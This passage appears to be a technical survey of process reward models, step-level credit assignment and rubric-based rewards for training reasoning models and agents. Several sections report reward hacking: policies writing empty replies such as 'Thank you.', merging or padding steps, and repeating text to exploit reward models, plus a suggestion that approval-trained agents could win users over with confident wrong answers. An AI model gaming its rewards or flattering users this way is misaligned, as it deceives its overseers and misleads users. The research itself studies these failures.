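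The 53.3% result depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions, where the combined reward reached 82.5% and the other two rewards reached 60%. Without that set, the combined reward's lead over answer matching on Qwen2.5-Math-7B shrinks from 5.0 to 0.6 points. On the other two policies, it still leads by more than 3 points.

Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. After about 270 updates with PRM rewards alone, the PRM's scores rose while answer accuracy dropped sharply. The policy had learned to write empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if it is the entire response. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only PRM rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues later saw the same failure in policies trained on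 a supervised PRM.

The choice of baseline can also cause reward hacking. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward per step from every step, solutions with more steps lost more reward. Suppose two solutions each have a total reward of 0.3 and the average step reward is 0.1. A three-step solution ends up with 0, while a one-step solution keeps 0.2. Their policy learned to write its whole solution as one very long step. They fixed this by computing the baseline per token instead.

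Even the combined reward failed when they doubled the weight of the PRM scores. After 361 updates, some long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, which looks only at the final answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving zero reward to repetitive responses helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. The PRM did not catch the repetition either, because its training data contained no examples of it.

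### Measuring each step by the answers it leads to

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, get step-level credit without a PRM. The only reward in their method is whether the final answer is right. To find out how much a step helped, the current policy completes the solution K times from just before the step and K times from just after it. The difference in success rates is the step's advantage:

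$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t), \qquad \hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

Here s_t is the partial solution before step t, η_k is a completion, and R is 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. For the last step, the solution's outcome replaces the first term. The formula measures progress under the policy itself. Setlur and colleagues argued that adding such progress to an outcome reward adds nothing new on average, but VinePPO uses it in place of PPO's usual advantage. The average update still moves the policy towards more correct answers. A filler step that doesn't change the policy's chance of a correct answer gets zero advantage on average.

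PPO normally estimates these values with a second network. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared that network's estimates with success rates from 256 completions of each partial solution. For most of training, the network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because later steps vary more and look less like its training data. VinePPO's errors shrank there, since a policy near the end of a solution usually either succeeds or fails consistently.

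The VinePPO experiments used nine completions per value estimate and trained policies with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on MATH and GSM8K. On both datasets, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO and GRPO. Its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller policy and up to twice as long with the larger one, but it still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller policy and two thirds of the time with the larger. VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, so this is good evidence that credit assignment matters on these problems.

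The estimates for single steps are noisy. If the true success rate is 0.5, nine completions give a standard error of about 0.17, while most steps barely change the success rate. VinePPO relies on these errors averaging out over many updates. It also takes a lot of compute for long reasoning, since a ten-step solution already needs about 90 extra completions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds that restarting a model from its written text may not exactly reproduce its earlier state, which could bias the estimates. *TPPO* (2026) instead tries to improve the learned value network, which requires no extra completions.

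Like completion labelling, VinePPO gives no signal on problems the policy never solves.

### Limiting what PRM scores can change

Other methods keep the PRM but give priority to the answer check. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) adopted this approach after adding PRM scores directly to GRPO failed on problems with images. One version added the average step score to the outcome reward, and the other gave each step its own score. Both were less accurate than ordinary GRPO, and their responses became shorter.

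This shortening is the opposite of the padding that Gao and colleagues saw. The paper traces the shortening to the training labels, which mark steps after a first error as wrong, so the PRM learns to give later steps lower scores. A policy can then raise its average score by writing fewer steps. For example, dropping the last step of the solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would raise the average from 0.67 to 0.85.

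The paper found that the PRM could still choose good solutions and locate errors during training, so it kept only that part of the signal. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0. A correct answer gets 1, unless some step's score falls by more than a set proportion from the previous step's, in which case it gets 1 − γ, where γ is a fixed penalty. In the example, the fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is 63%, so a correct answer would get the reduced reward if the threshold were 50%. No pattern of step scores can raise the reward above 1. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 54.7% to 58.2% on average over six benchmarks, a gain that includes the effect of the outcome reward.

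For code, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a similar method, Posterior GRPO, which rewards the quality of the reasoning only if the final program is correct.

These rules distinguish among successful responses but give no signal when every response fails. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only in that case, taking the advantages from the PRM's scores. When some responses to a prompt are right and others wrong, the method is ordinary GRPO.

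Such failures are common on hard problems. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in a group 66% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 41.7% of MATH prompts, and still did so on 39.3% after one pass of GRPO training.

For these prompts, VeriGate calculates each step's advantage by adding up the PRM scores from that step to the end, subtracting the average of all such sums in the group, and dividing by their standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that these advantages stay the same if a change in the policy's style shifts or rescales every sum for a prompt by the same amount.

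The proof does not cover padding, which raises the sums of one response but not the others. Suppose a group contains the solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and a copy with the five filler steps. The sums average about 3.2. The padded copy's bad third step has a sum of 5.05, so its advantage is positive, while the short version's good first step has a sum of 2.0, so its advantage is negative. The main protection is therefore the gate, which removes the PRM's influence once any response to the prompt succeeds.

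The ablations point the same way. The table shows average accuracy over six test sets for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on MATH.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| One PRM score per solution, always | 10.0% |
| One PRM score per solution, only if all answers fail | 26.7% |
| PRM scores per step, always | 21.7% |
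| PRM scores per step, only if all answers fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting when the PRM applied raised accuracy by 16.7 points for whole-solution scores and 6.1 points for step scores. With this restriction, accuracy was only 1.1 points higher with step scores than with whole-solution scores.

The VeriGate abstract reports gains of about 20% and 12%, which are averages of relative improvements. VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 percentage points with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and by 1.6 with the 7-billion-parameter one. Most of the smaller policy's gain came from the AMC problems, and without them Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, would be about one percentage point ahead of VeriGate. For the larger policy, one extra correct answer on the 30-question AIME test accounts for most of the 12%.

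Agrawal and colleagues also checked for hacking by scoring the trained policies with a second PRM, the one from Math-Shepherd. A policy that exploits one PRM's mistakes may score poorly with another. The policy trained always to optimise a single PRM score per solution averaged 0.51 with the PRM used in training but only 0.03 with the second. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies reached the right answer in under 2% of cases, so a higher score from the second PRM did not mean more correct answers.

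When Gan and colleagues used PRMs under the same condition, only the one trained on both step and outcome labels helped. A gate limits how often a PRM can cause harm, but the PRM must still be reasonably accurate on the hardest problems, where accuracy is usually lowest.

### A teacher's probability for every token

On-policy distillation gives a signal at every token without a PRM. The policy writes a response, and a second model, the teacher, reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The reward for token y_t is

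$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where π_θ is the policy and y_{<t} is the problem and everything written so far. Suppose the policy has reached "5x = 6x −" in the fraction problem and gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 14 a probability of 0.4. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.02 and 0.97 (invented figures), writing 7 earns −3.4 and writing 14 earns +0.9. The penalty falls exactly where the mistake occurs. Ordinary distillation trains a policy on text that the teacher wrote, whereas here the policy gets feedback on its own mistakes.

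The average reward at each token is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the policy's probabilities match the teacher's. A policy therefore cannot accumulate unlimited reward by adding filler. However, if the method sums rewards over the whole response, the policy can still get a higher total by stopping early.

The teacher must have abilities or information that the policy lacks. It can be a stronger model, or the same model with privileged information that the policy won't have at test time, such as the correct answer, a worked solution or a rubric. The reward measures agreement with the teacher rather than correctness, so it can penalize a valid but unusual step and doesn't penalize a mistake that the teacher would also make. The method therefore suits transferring an ability that some model already has, while an answer check can reward solutions that no available teacher would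 find.

### DeepSeek's reasons for rejecting PRMs

DeepSeek tried step scores in *DeepSeekMath* but left them out when it trained its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned by GRPO from two simple rules. One checked the final answer or ran the code against test cases, and the other checked the format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any scores for intermediate steps. The model also learned to reconsider its work and try other approaches.

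DeepSeek decided against learned outcome and process reward models for reasoning because they were open to hacking in large-scale training and took substantial resources to retrain. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts DeepSeek's more specific objections to PRMs after an early attempt failed: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

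Steps are hard to define, but the problem is manageable in mathematics. PRMs trained on steps split at line breaks, or on chunks chosen by a model, have worked well enough to find errors, and VinePPO requires only a place to cut the text. The problem is more serious for reasoning models like R1, which PRM guidance usually made less accurate in tests by Dontsov and colleagues.

Labelling steps has become much easier since then. The judge that Fan and colleagues trained on outcome labels alone is better at finding the first error in a solution than the PRMs of early 2025 were. But it still needs known outcomes for training, and it has been tested mainly on mathematics.

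Later experiments support the warning about hacking. Gao and colleagues saw hacking even with an answer check, Cheng and colleagues saw it in every run that used only PRM rewards, and Rahman and colleagues saw policies both pad and merge their steps. The word "inevitably" is too strong for methods in which the outcome check limits the PRM's influence. These methods need known answers, however, so the PRM cannot replace the answer key. PRIME retrains its reward model with less extra work by using outcomes that the training run already collects.

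None of this shows that DeepSeek made the wrong choice. Most experiments in which step scores helped used policies with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the gains over a good outcome-only method were usually a few points. DeepSeek was also cautious with the learned rewards it used to make R1 more helpful and harmless. It included the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use risked reward hacking.

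### What other laboratories have disclosed

Little has been published about whether other leading laboratories train models on per-step rewards. OpenAI published PRM800K and the best-known evidence for process supervision, but Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only to select solutions, not to train the policy. Luo and colleagues likewise used a PRM with Google's Gemini Pro to choose among finished answers. Alibaba's Qwen team has released PRMs, but according to Gao and colleagues, it used an ORM as the learned reward when training its Qwen2.5-Math models with reinforcement learning.

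OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have said publicly whether they train their current reasoning models on step scores. One could infer from DeepSeek's experience that they rely mainly on outcome checks wherever these exist. The warning by Korbak and colleagues also gives them a safety reason to avoid rewarding visible reasoning. But laboratories with stronger judges and more computing power may have found unpublished uses for step scores, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

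## Why the method has stayed mostly in mathematics, and attempts to move it

Nearly all the PRMs described so far score solutions to mathematics problems. These solutions divide into steps, a reader can check most steps using only the problem and the lines above, and a program can check the final answer against an answer key. Human labelling depends mostly on steps that people can check, while completion labelling depends on the answer key. The chemistry and physics exams on which Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM also met these three conditions, so they were only a small move away from mathematics.

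### Where the conditions hold

| Task | Clear steps | Steps checkable on their own | Endings a program can grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes, by a proof checker | Yes |
| Code | Partly | Rarely | Yes, with unit tests |
| Science exam questions | Yes | Partly, since many steps rely on outside facts | Yes |
| Questions answered by searching | Yes, one per search | Only against the documents found | Yes, if the answer is short |
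| Tool-using agents | Yes, one per turn | Rarely | Sometimes, from the final state |
| Medical advice | Partly | Only by specialists | No, except in exams |
| Essays | No | No | No |

Formal proof meets the conditions even better than ordinary mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, the user writes in a formal language and a program checks every inference, so nobody has to label steps as valid. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes FOVER, which uses Isabelle and the automatic logic solver Z3 to produce step labels for training a PRM. But a proof checker doesn't measure whether a correct step brings the proof closer to completion. For example, a proof that a number is at least 3 may validly reduce the goal to showing that it is at least 5, which could be false. A model that estimates progress can therefore still help a search for proofs, although a PRM that judges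 only correctness adds nothing to the checker.

Unit tests can grade finished programs, so completion labelling works for code. The same survey lists CodePRM, which gets its step labels from tree search and from running the code. Single lines are harder to judge. Whether a counter should start at zero depends on the loop that uses it later, and an unfinished program often won't run.

Science exams have answer keys, but checking a step may require a fact that the problem does not state. Many are also multiple-choice, so a completion can reach the right answer by guessing, which makes completion-based labels less reliable. For agents, sampling completions from the middle of a run requires restoring the environment to that point, which is difficult if the agent has already sent an email.

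Medical advice and essays have no answer key. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that open-ended tasks can have several valid outcomes, and that their quality may depend on context, preferences or long-term consequences. Essays also lack separable steps, since the same paragraph can be essential in one essay and redundant in another.

### Other subjects with an answer key

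Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested mathematics PRMs on about 150 questions in each of 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of university-level multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions per question, and the researchers chose the answer by a vote that weighted each solution by its lowest PRM step score. In the subjects furthest from mathematics, four open PRMs improved on an unweighted majority vote by less than half a point on average.

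The researchers then built VersaPRM by taking a Llama-based PRM already trained on PRM800K and training it further on all 14 subjects. The new data were 84,098 solutions to 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was given the correct answer to each question and marked the first bad step in each solution, using definitions modelled on those for PRM800K.

The table shows the accuracy of majority voting and the points that each PRM added.

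| Subject | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Llama, PRM800K only | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| All 14 subjects | 57.2% | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.1 |

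The VersaPRM abstract gives the Qwen model's gain in law as 1.3 points, but in the full results that is Math-Shepherd's gain. The Llama column is the best comparison because VersaPRM started from that model. In law, the additional training produced about ten more correct answers among 145 questions. Familiarity with the question format does not explain all of the gain. When Zeng and colleagues trained two PRMs on equal amounts of the new data, the one trained on a random mix of subjects did better than the one trained only on mathematics questions, even in mathematics.

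The labels relied heavily on the correct answer and step definitions given in the prompt. In a manual check of 90 solutions, the researchers agreed with 83% of the labeller's verdicts that a solution was sound and 70% of its verdicts that one was faulty. Without the answer and definitions, agreement fell to 7% and 62%. They removed both at once, so it is unclear how much the answer alone contributed. In mathematics, Rahman and colleagues got better results by withholding the answer and taking a vote over 16 checks, but they used a newer reasoning model. VersaPRM shows that PRMs can be extended to new subjects when an answer key is available, but its labelling method would be hard to trust without one.

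### Whole-solution scores and long solutions

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* used VersaPRM's data to test whether gains like VersaPRM's required step labels. It compared direct-scoring and generative versions of ORMs and PRMs. In mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, the direct PRM selected better answers than the direct ORM. Across the 14 subjects, the generative ORM did best, the direct ORM and direct PRM were about equal, and the generative PRM did worst. VersaPRM's gains may therefore come more from the variety of its training subjects than from its step labels.

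This fairly compares the options available to a developer, but not step and outcome information in general. Outside mathematics, a program could produce nearly perfect outcome labels by matching answers, but Zeng and colleagues estimated that only about 75% of solutions had correct step labels.

Longer solutions also give a PRM more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, it will reject 10% of flawless five-step solutions and 64% of flawless 50-step ones. The paper proves a related result for PRMs that multiply their step scores. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the errors in the step scores also add up:

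$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

Here T is the number of steps, u_t is the true probability that step t is correct if the earlier steps are, and û_t is the PRM's estimate. The variance of the error, averaged over steps, is at least σ². Errors more than k steps apart are unrelated, and ρ limits how far nearby errors can cancel. If σ² is larger than 2kρ, the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to T.

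The paper proves a bound for ORMs that does not depend on length, but it assumes that the variance of an ORM's error stays below a fixed limit. Long solutions might well be harder for an ORM too. Also, the theorem covers products of step scores, whereas the direct PRM in the experiments used the lowest step score.

The measurements support part of the argument. As solutions got longer, both PRMs got worse relative to the ORMs at judging whether the answer was right. Across subjects, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting was smaller where solutions were longer, with a correlation of −0.61. The direct PRM's gain was almost uncorrelated with length (−0.06).

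The generative PRM's training data may also have hurt it. A filter kept a written check only if the verdicts matched the step labels all the way to the first error, which is harder on a long solution. This left 94,156 checks, mostly on shorter solutions, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM, whose checks had to match only the outcome. Relabelling the steps with another model and loosening the filter both let more solutions through, but the mix stayed about as skewed toward shorter ones and the results did not improve, so the cause remains uncertain.

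The ORMs were also better at judging solutions that recover from a mistake. Their accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so they were not simply recognising correct answers.

### Checking steps against retrieved documents

An agent that answers questions by searching can make logical statements that the documents it found don't support. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, trained a PRM to check both the reasoning and the evidence. A policy attempted each of 2,000 questions 16 times, and most of the questions required facts from several documents. QwQ-32B then marked 109,664 steps as good or bad and explained each verdict, and an 8-billion-parameter PRM learned to do the same. The labels continue past the first error because an agent can recover from a failed search by trying a better one.

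To check the labels, the team marked the steps in 50 runs by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of them. Claude Opus 4.7, following the same rubric, agreed on 81% of about 500 steps. Agreement was 91% on final answers and 77% on searches, but only 56% on steps with reasoning alone, where kappa was 0.12. These steps made up only 0.5% of the training data, so the disagreement probably did little harm. But they give a judge the least evidence to check, and a task with no documents or known answers would have many more of them.

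The PRM improved answer selection. Kim and colleagues compared voting methods with 128 runs per question, scoring each method by the word overlap between its chosen answer and the correct one.

| Vote | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 54.6 | 43.9 | 49.2 |
| Weighted by VersaPRM | 53.9 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Weighted by the retrieval PRM | 59.5 | 46.5 | 50.8 |

The retrieval PRM's lead was largest on HotpotQA, the source of some of its training questions. VersaPRM's training on 14 subjects did not help it here, perhaps because it had not learned to compare claims with documents. When VersaPRM or a Qwen mathematics PRM picked the single highest-scoring run, accuracy was often lower than with majority voting and fell as more candidates were added.

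To train the policy, the researchers explored several next steps from each partial run and gave each step s the value

$$V(s) = \bar{Q}(s) + 0.3\,\hat{r}(s)$$

where Q̄ mostly reflects how well runs through that step matched the correct answer, and r̂ is the PRM's verdict, 1 or 0. They then used DPO to make the policy prefer higher-valued steps. Averaged over five benchmarks, 34.5% of the trained policy's answers exactly matched the reference, compared with 32.7% when they left out the PRM. The benefit depended on the weight given to the PRM. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 gave 31.4%, worse than no PRM, while a weight of 1 gave 33.4%.

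Although PRO-Step judges evidence at each step, it still depends on known answers. QwQ-32B was given the correct answer when it labelled the steps, and training used only pairs where the preferred step led to a clearly better final result.

### Tracing credit through a checking program

A program can inspect the results of some agent tasks that have no written answer key. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the program checks whether the agent bought the right kind of product, with the requested features and within budget. If the agent finds the right shoes but buys the wrong size, GRPO gives every action in the run the same advantage.

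Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, get more detailed credit from the program itself. They divide it into separate checks, about six per WebShop task, and test that these together reproduce the original score. The agent's log then shows which action affected each check, such as the click that selected the size. In a successful run, the method looks for a small set of checks whose failure would have lowered the score. In an unsuccessful one, it looks for checks whose repair would have raised it. Only actions linked to those checks receive a correction:

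$$A_t^{\text{final}} = A^{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\text{clip}(A_t^{\text{VICT}}, -c, c)$$

The base advantage comes from the whole run, as in GRPO. The correction applies to action t, λ sets its weight, and clipping keeps it between −c and c. If the log provides no reliable link, the action keeps its base advantage.

The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter policy. ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household tasks.

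| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Checks linked to random actions | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Reward for every check passed | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| Best other step-credit method | 91.4% | 76.2% |
| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

VICT beat GRPO by more than 16 points on both tasks, a much larger gain than PRMs usually added to answer matching in mathematics. One possible reason is that an agent's run can contain dozens of actions, but only a few decide the result. Linking VICT's checks to random actions gave almost no benefit, so most of the gain came from crediting the right actions.

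The method needs a program that developers can divide into checks, but no step labels or PRM. Adapting each program took 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work. Li and colleagues consider the method less suitable for learned judges, which lack separate checks that developers can run and trace.

### Scoring progress without an answer key

A general language model can score an agent's run without an answer key or a checking program. But judges that output a single number often give different runs the same score, which happened in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, reduce ties by using the judge's probabilities for all the possible scores:

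$$\bar{s}_{c,k} = \sum_{g} \phi_g\, p_{c,k}(g), \qquad R = \text{mean of } \bar{s}_{c,k} \text{ over all } c \text{ and } k$$

Here p_{c,k}(g) is the probability the judge assigns to score g in its k-th assessment of the run on criterion c, and φ_g is the numerical value of that score. The run's reward R is the probability-weighted score, averaged over all criteria and repeated assessments. Suppose the judge gives one run a 60% chance of scoring 14 and a 40% chance of scoring 15, and gives another run a 90% chance of 14 and a 10% chance of 15. An ordinary judge gives both runs 14, the more likely score, but their probability-weighted scores are 14.4 and 14.1.

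In a test on pairs of successful and failed runs, the judge preferred the successful run 77.5% of the time with 20 possible scores, compared with 73.1% at the coarsest setting. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%. The judge needed no task-specific training, but it still chose the failed run in about a fifth of the pairs. The researchers could measure this error rate because Terminal-Bench has programs that check the results, but the rate would be unknown on a task with no way to grade the results.

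The same method can score progress partway through a run. On robotics tasks, the scores rose almost steadily, with a mean correlation of 0.966 between a step's score and its place in the run. This is weak evidence that they measure progress, since simply counting steps would give a correlation of 1. The training results are more informative. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, a robot policy learned about 1.8 times as efficiently from these scores as from rewards for final success alone. For Qwen3-8B on MATH, where final-answer rewards already work well, the figure was only 1.1.

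A judge has more evidence when it can see what happened after an action. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that reads the next user reply, tool output or test result before scoring the agent's previous turn. The judge rates the turn good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. A reply such as "you should have checked the file first" also provides a hint. The agent's own model, with the hint added to its prompt, then acts as the teacher for on-policy distillation.

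This works without an answer key and can use feedback from ordinary conversations. In simulations with users from different professions, the model adapted to each user's preferences in about ten sessions. But a satisfied reply shows only that the user was pleased, so an agent trained on such replies could learn to win approval with a confident wrong answer. This would be a short-term version of the manipulation Uesato and colleagues warned about.

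### When nothing can grade the ending

Completion labelling counts how many sampled completions succeed, so it needs a way to check each one. An essay has no answer key, so sampling eight endings from its second paragraph does not show how many succeeded, and sampling more does not help. Voting cannot replace the answer key, because two good essays rarely match.

The same difficulty limits completion labelling in medicine. Zheng and colleagues' survey describes MedS3, a system that starts from about 8,000 human-curated examples and generates more reasoning whose results a rule can verify. This works for exam questions with known answers, but it cannot label the steps in advice to a patient if nobody knows which treatment would have worked best.

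A judge could grade the completions instead, but the labels would be noisy. Suppose its scores range from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across completions. The average of eight scores then has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between the averages before and after a paragraph has a standard error of about 0.10. A single paragraph seldom changes an essay's quality that much, so most of the progress labels would reflect noise more than real change.

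More completions would reduce the noise but not the judge's biases. If the judge favours confident claims, a paragraph that commits the essay to an overconfident thesis could raise the score of every completion and so receive too high a label.

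## Using written criteria as rewards in open-ended tasks

A judge that gives an essay or a piece of medical advice one overall score has to decide what counts as good. Developers can instead write the requirements in advance and have the judge check them one at a time. This method needs no answer key or sampled completions, but someone has to write the requirements, and the judge has to apply them correctly.

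### From a list of criteria to a reward

For each prompt x, someone writes k criteria and gives each one a weight w_j. The judge reads a response y and marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short lists of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained policies with this formula in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They point out that answer matching is a special case in which the only criterion is that the final answer matches the key.

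One of their medical prompts describes a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky. The table shows four of the prompt's seven criteria in shortened form, with the weights the researchers gave to essential, important and optional criteria. The two responses are invented.

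| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Says that the deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 1.3/3.0 = 0.43 | 1.7/3.0 = 0.57 |

Response A recommends the full 780 mEq. It scores lower than B but higher than a response that gives the safe dose and nothing else, which would get 0.33. A weighted sum lets credit on other points offset a dangerous mistake.

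### HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

Physicians supplied the criteria for HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations for testing models. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries took part. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) count 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, in their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Leading models had doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

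Gunjal and colleagues used criteria for training as well as testing. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts that had reference answers. From those answers, they used GPT-4o to write the medical criteria and o3-mini to write the science criteria. Each prompt had 7.5 criteria on average. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt and using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

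The experiments compared two ways of using the criteria. Explicit aggregation uses the formula above. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The main baselines were a judge that gave the same kind of rating without criteria and one that compared the response with the reference answer.

Implicit aggregation worked best. It beat the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its lead over rating against the reference answer was small. A generic list of criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt. Since implicit aggregation never adds up separate verdicts, these results mainly show that written criteria help a judge rate whole responses. They are weaker evidence on whether a verdict on each criterion is a useful training signal.

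A smaller experiment helps separate the value of the criteria from that of the reference answers. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training reward | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without criteria | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by model-written criteria | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Criteria alone and reference answers alone each added about eight points, and together they added twelve. The paper says that even its weakest rubric method clearly beat rating against the reference, but the difference was only 0.3 points. Physician-written criteria gave 34.8%, about the same as model-written criteria based on reference answers. When GPT-4o wrote the criteria without seeing a reference answer, the policy reached 34.2%, compared with 31.1% for the weakest of the six writers tested.

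The range of criteria mattered more than their weights. Training on the essential criteria alone gave a score of 34.9%, and training on all of them gave 37.2%. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%.

GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain on HealthBench may come from learning what this judge accepts. However, the policies trained on plain ratings had the same advantage, and the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain this way because its questions have fixed answers.

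### Two meanings of "dense"

Papers often call rubric rewards dense, but use the word for two different properties. A graded reward can take many values, so it separates responses that a pass-or-fail reward would score the same. A localised reward shows which part of a response raised or lowered it. PRM scores are both graded and localised.

A weighted sum of criteria allows partial credit, but it doesn't reward parts of a response separately, because GRPO turns the sum into one advantage for the whole response. If A and B were the only responses in a group, the update would make all of A less likely, including its correct calculation. The judge's verdicts identified which criteria A had failed, but adding them up discarded that information. Newer methods, including CoCA and DRACO, try to divide the verdicts among the parts of a response.

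Even a merely graded reward can help GRPO by making groups with identical rewards rarer. With a pass-or-fail reward, success rate p and G independent responses, the probability of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each response succeeds with probability p = 0.1, all the responses in a group of G = 8 fail 43% of the time. Sampling 16 responses would lower this to 19% but double the compute. A graded reward can rank eight failed responses, so the policy can still learn which came closest.

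The ranking has to reflect real differences in quality, though. Suppose four responses score 0.50 and four score 0.54. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had scored 0 and four had scored 1. If the 0.04 difference comes from a judge's mistake, the policy gets a full-sized update in an arbitrary direction. Dr. GRPO keeps that update small by dropping the division.

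### Criteria from 100 expert judgments

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often groups give no signal. The policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewrites a user's question as a search query. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, had financial documents in mind but ran the experiment on Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions.

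Experts graded about 100 pairs of questions and rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: keeping the meaning of the question (weight 0.35), keeping its names and numbers (0.25), adding specific terms (0.25) and being a clean single-line query (0.15). A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The reward combines the rubric score with a graded retrieval score, which depends on how many of the top passages contain the answer and how high they rank:

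$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

The table shows Recall@3, which is how often the answer appears in the top three passages, and the share of groups in which rewards differ. The researchers measured that share on rewrites from the untrained policy.

| Reward | Recall@3 | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | 71.9% | |
| Pass or fail | 68.0% | 6.5% |
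| Graded retrieval score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded retrieval and rubric, a = 0.85 | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The abstract's gain of up to 6% is the six-point difference between the last row and the pass-or-fail reward. But training with the pass-or-fail reward gave worse queries than using the original question unchanged, and the gain over the original question was only two points.

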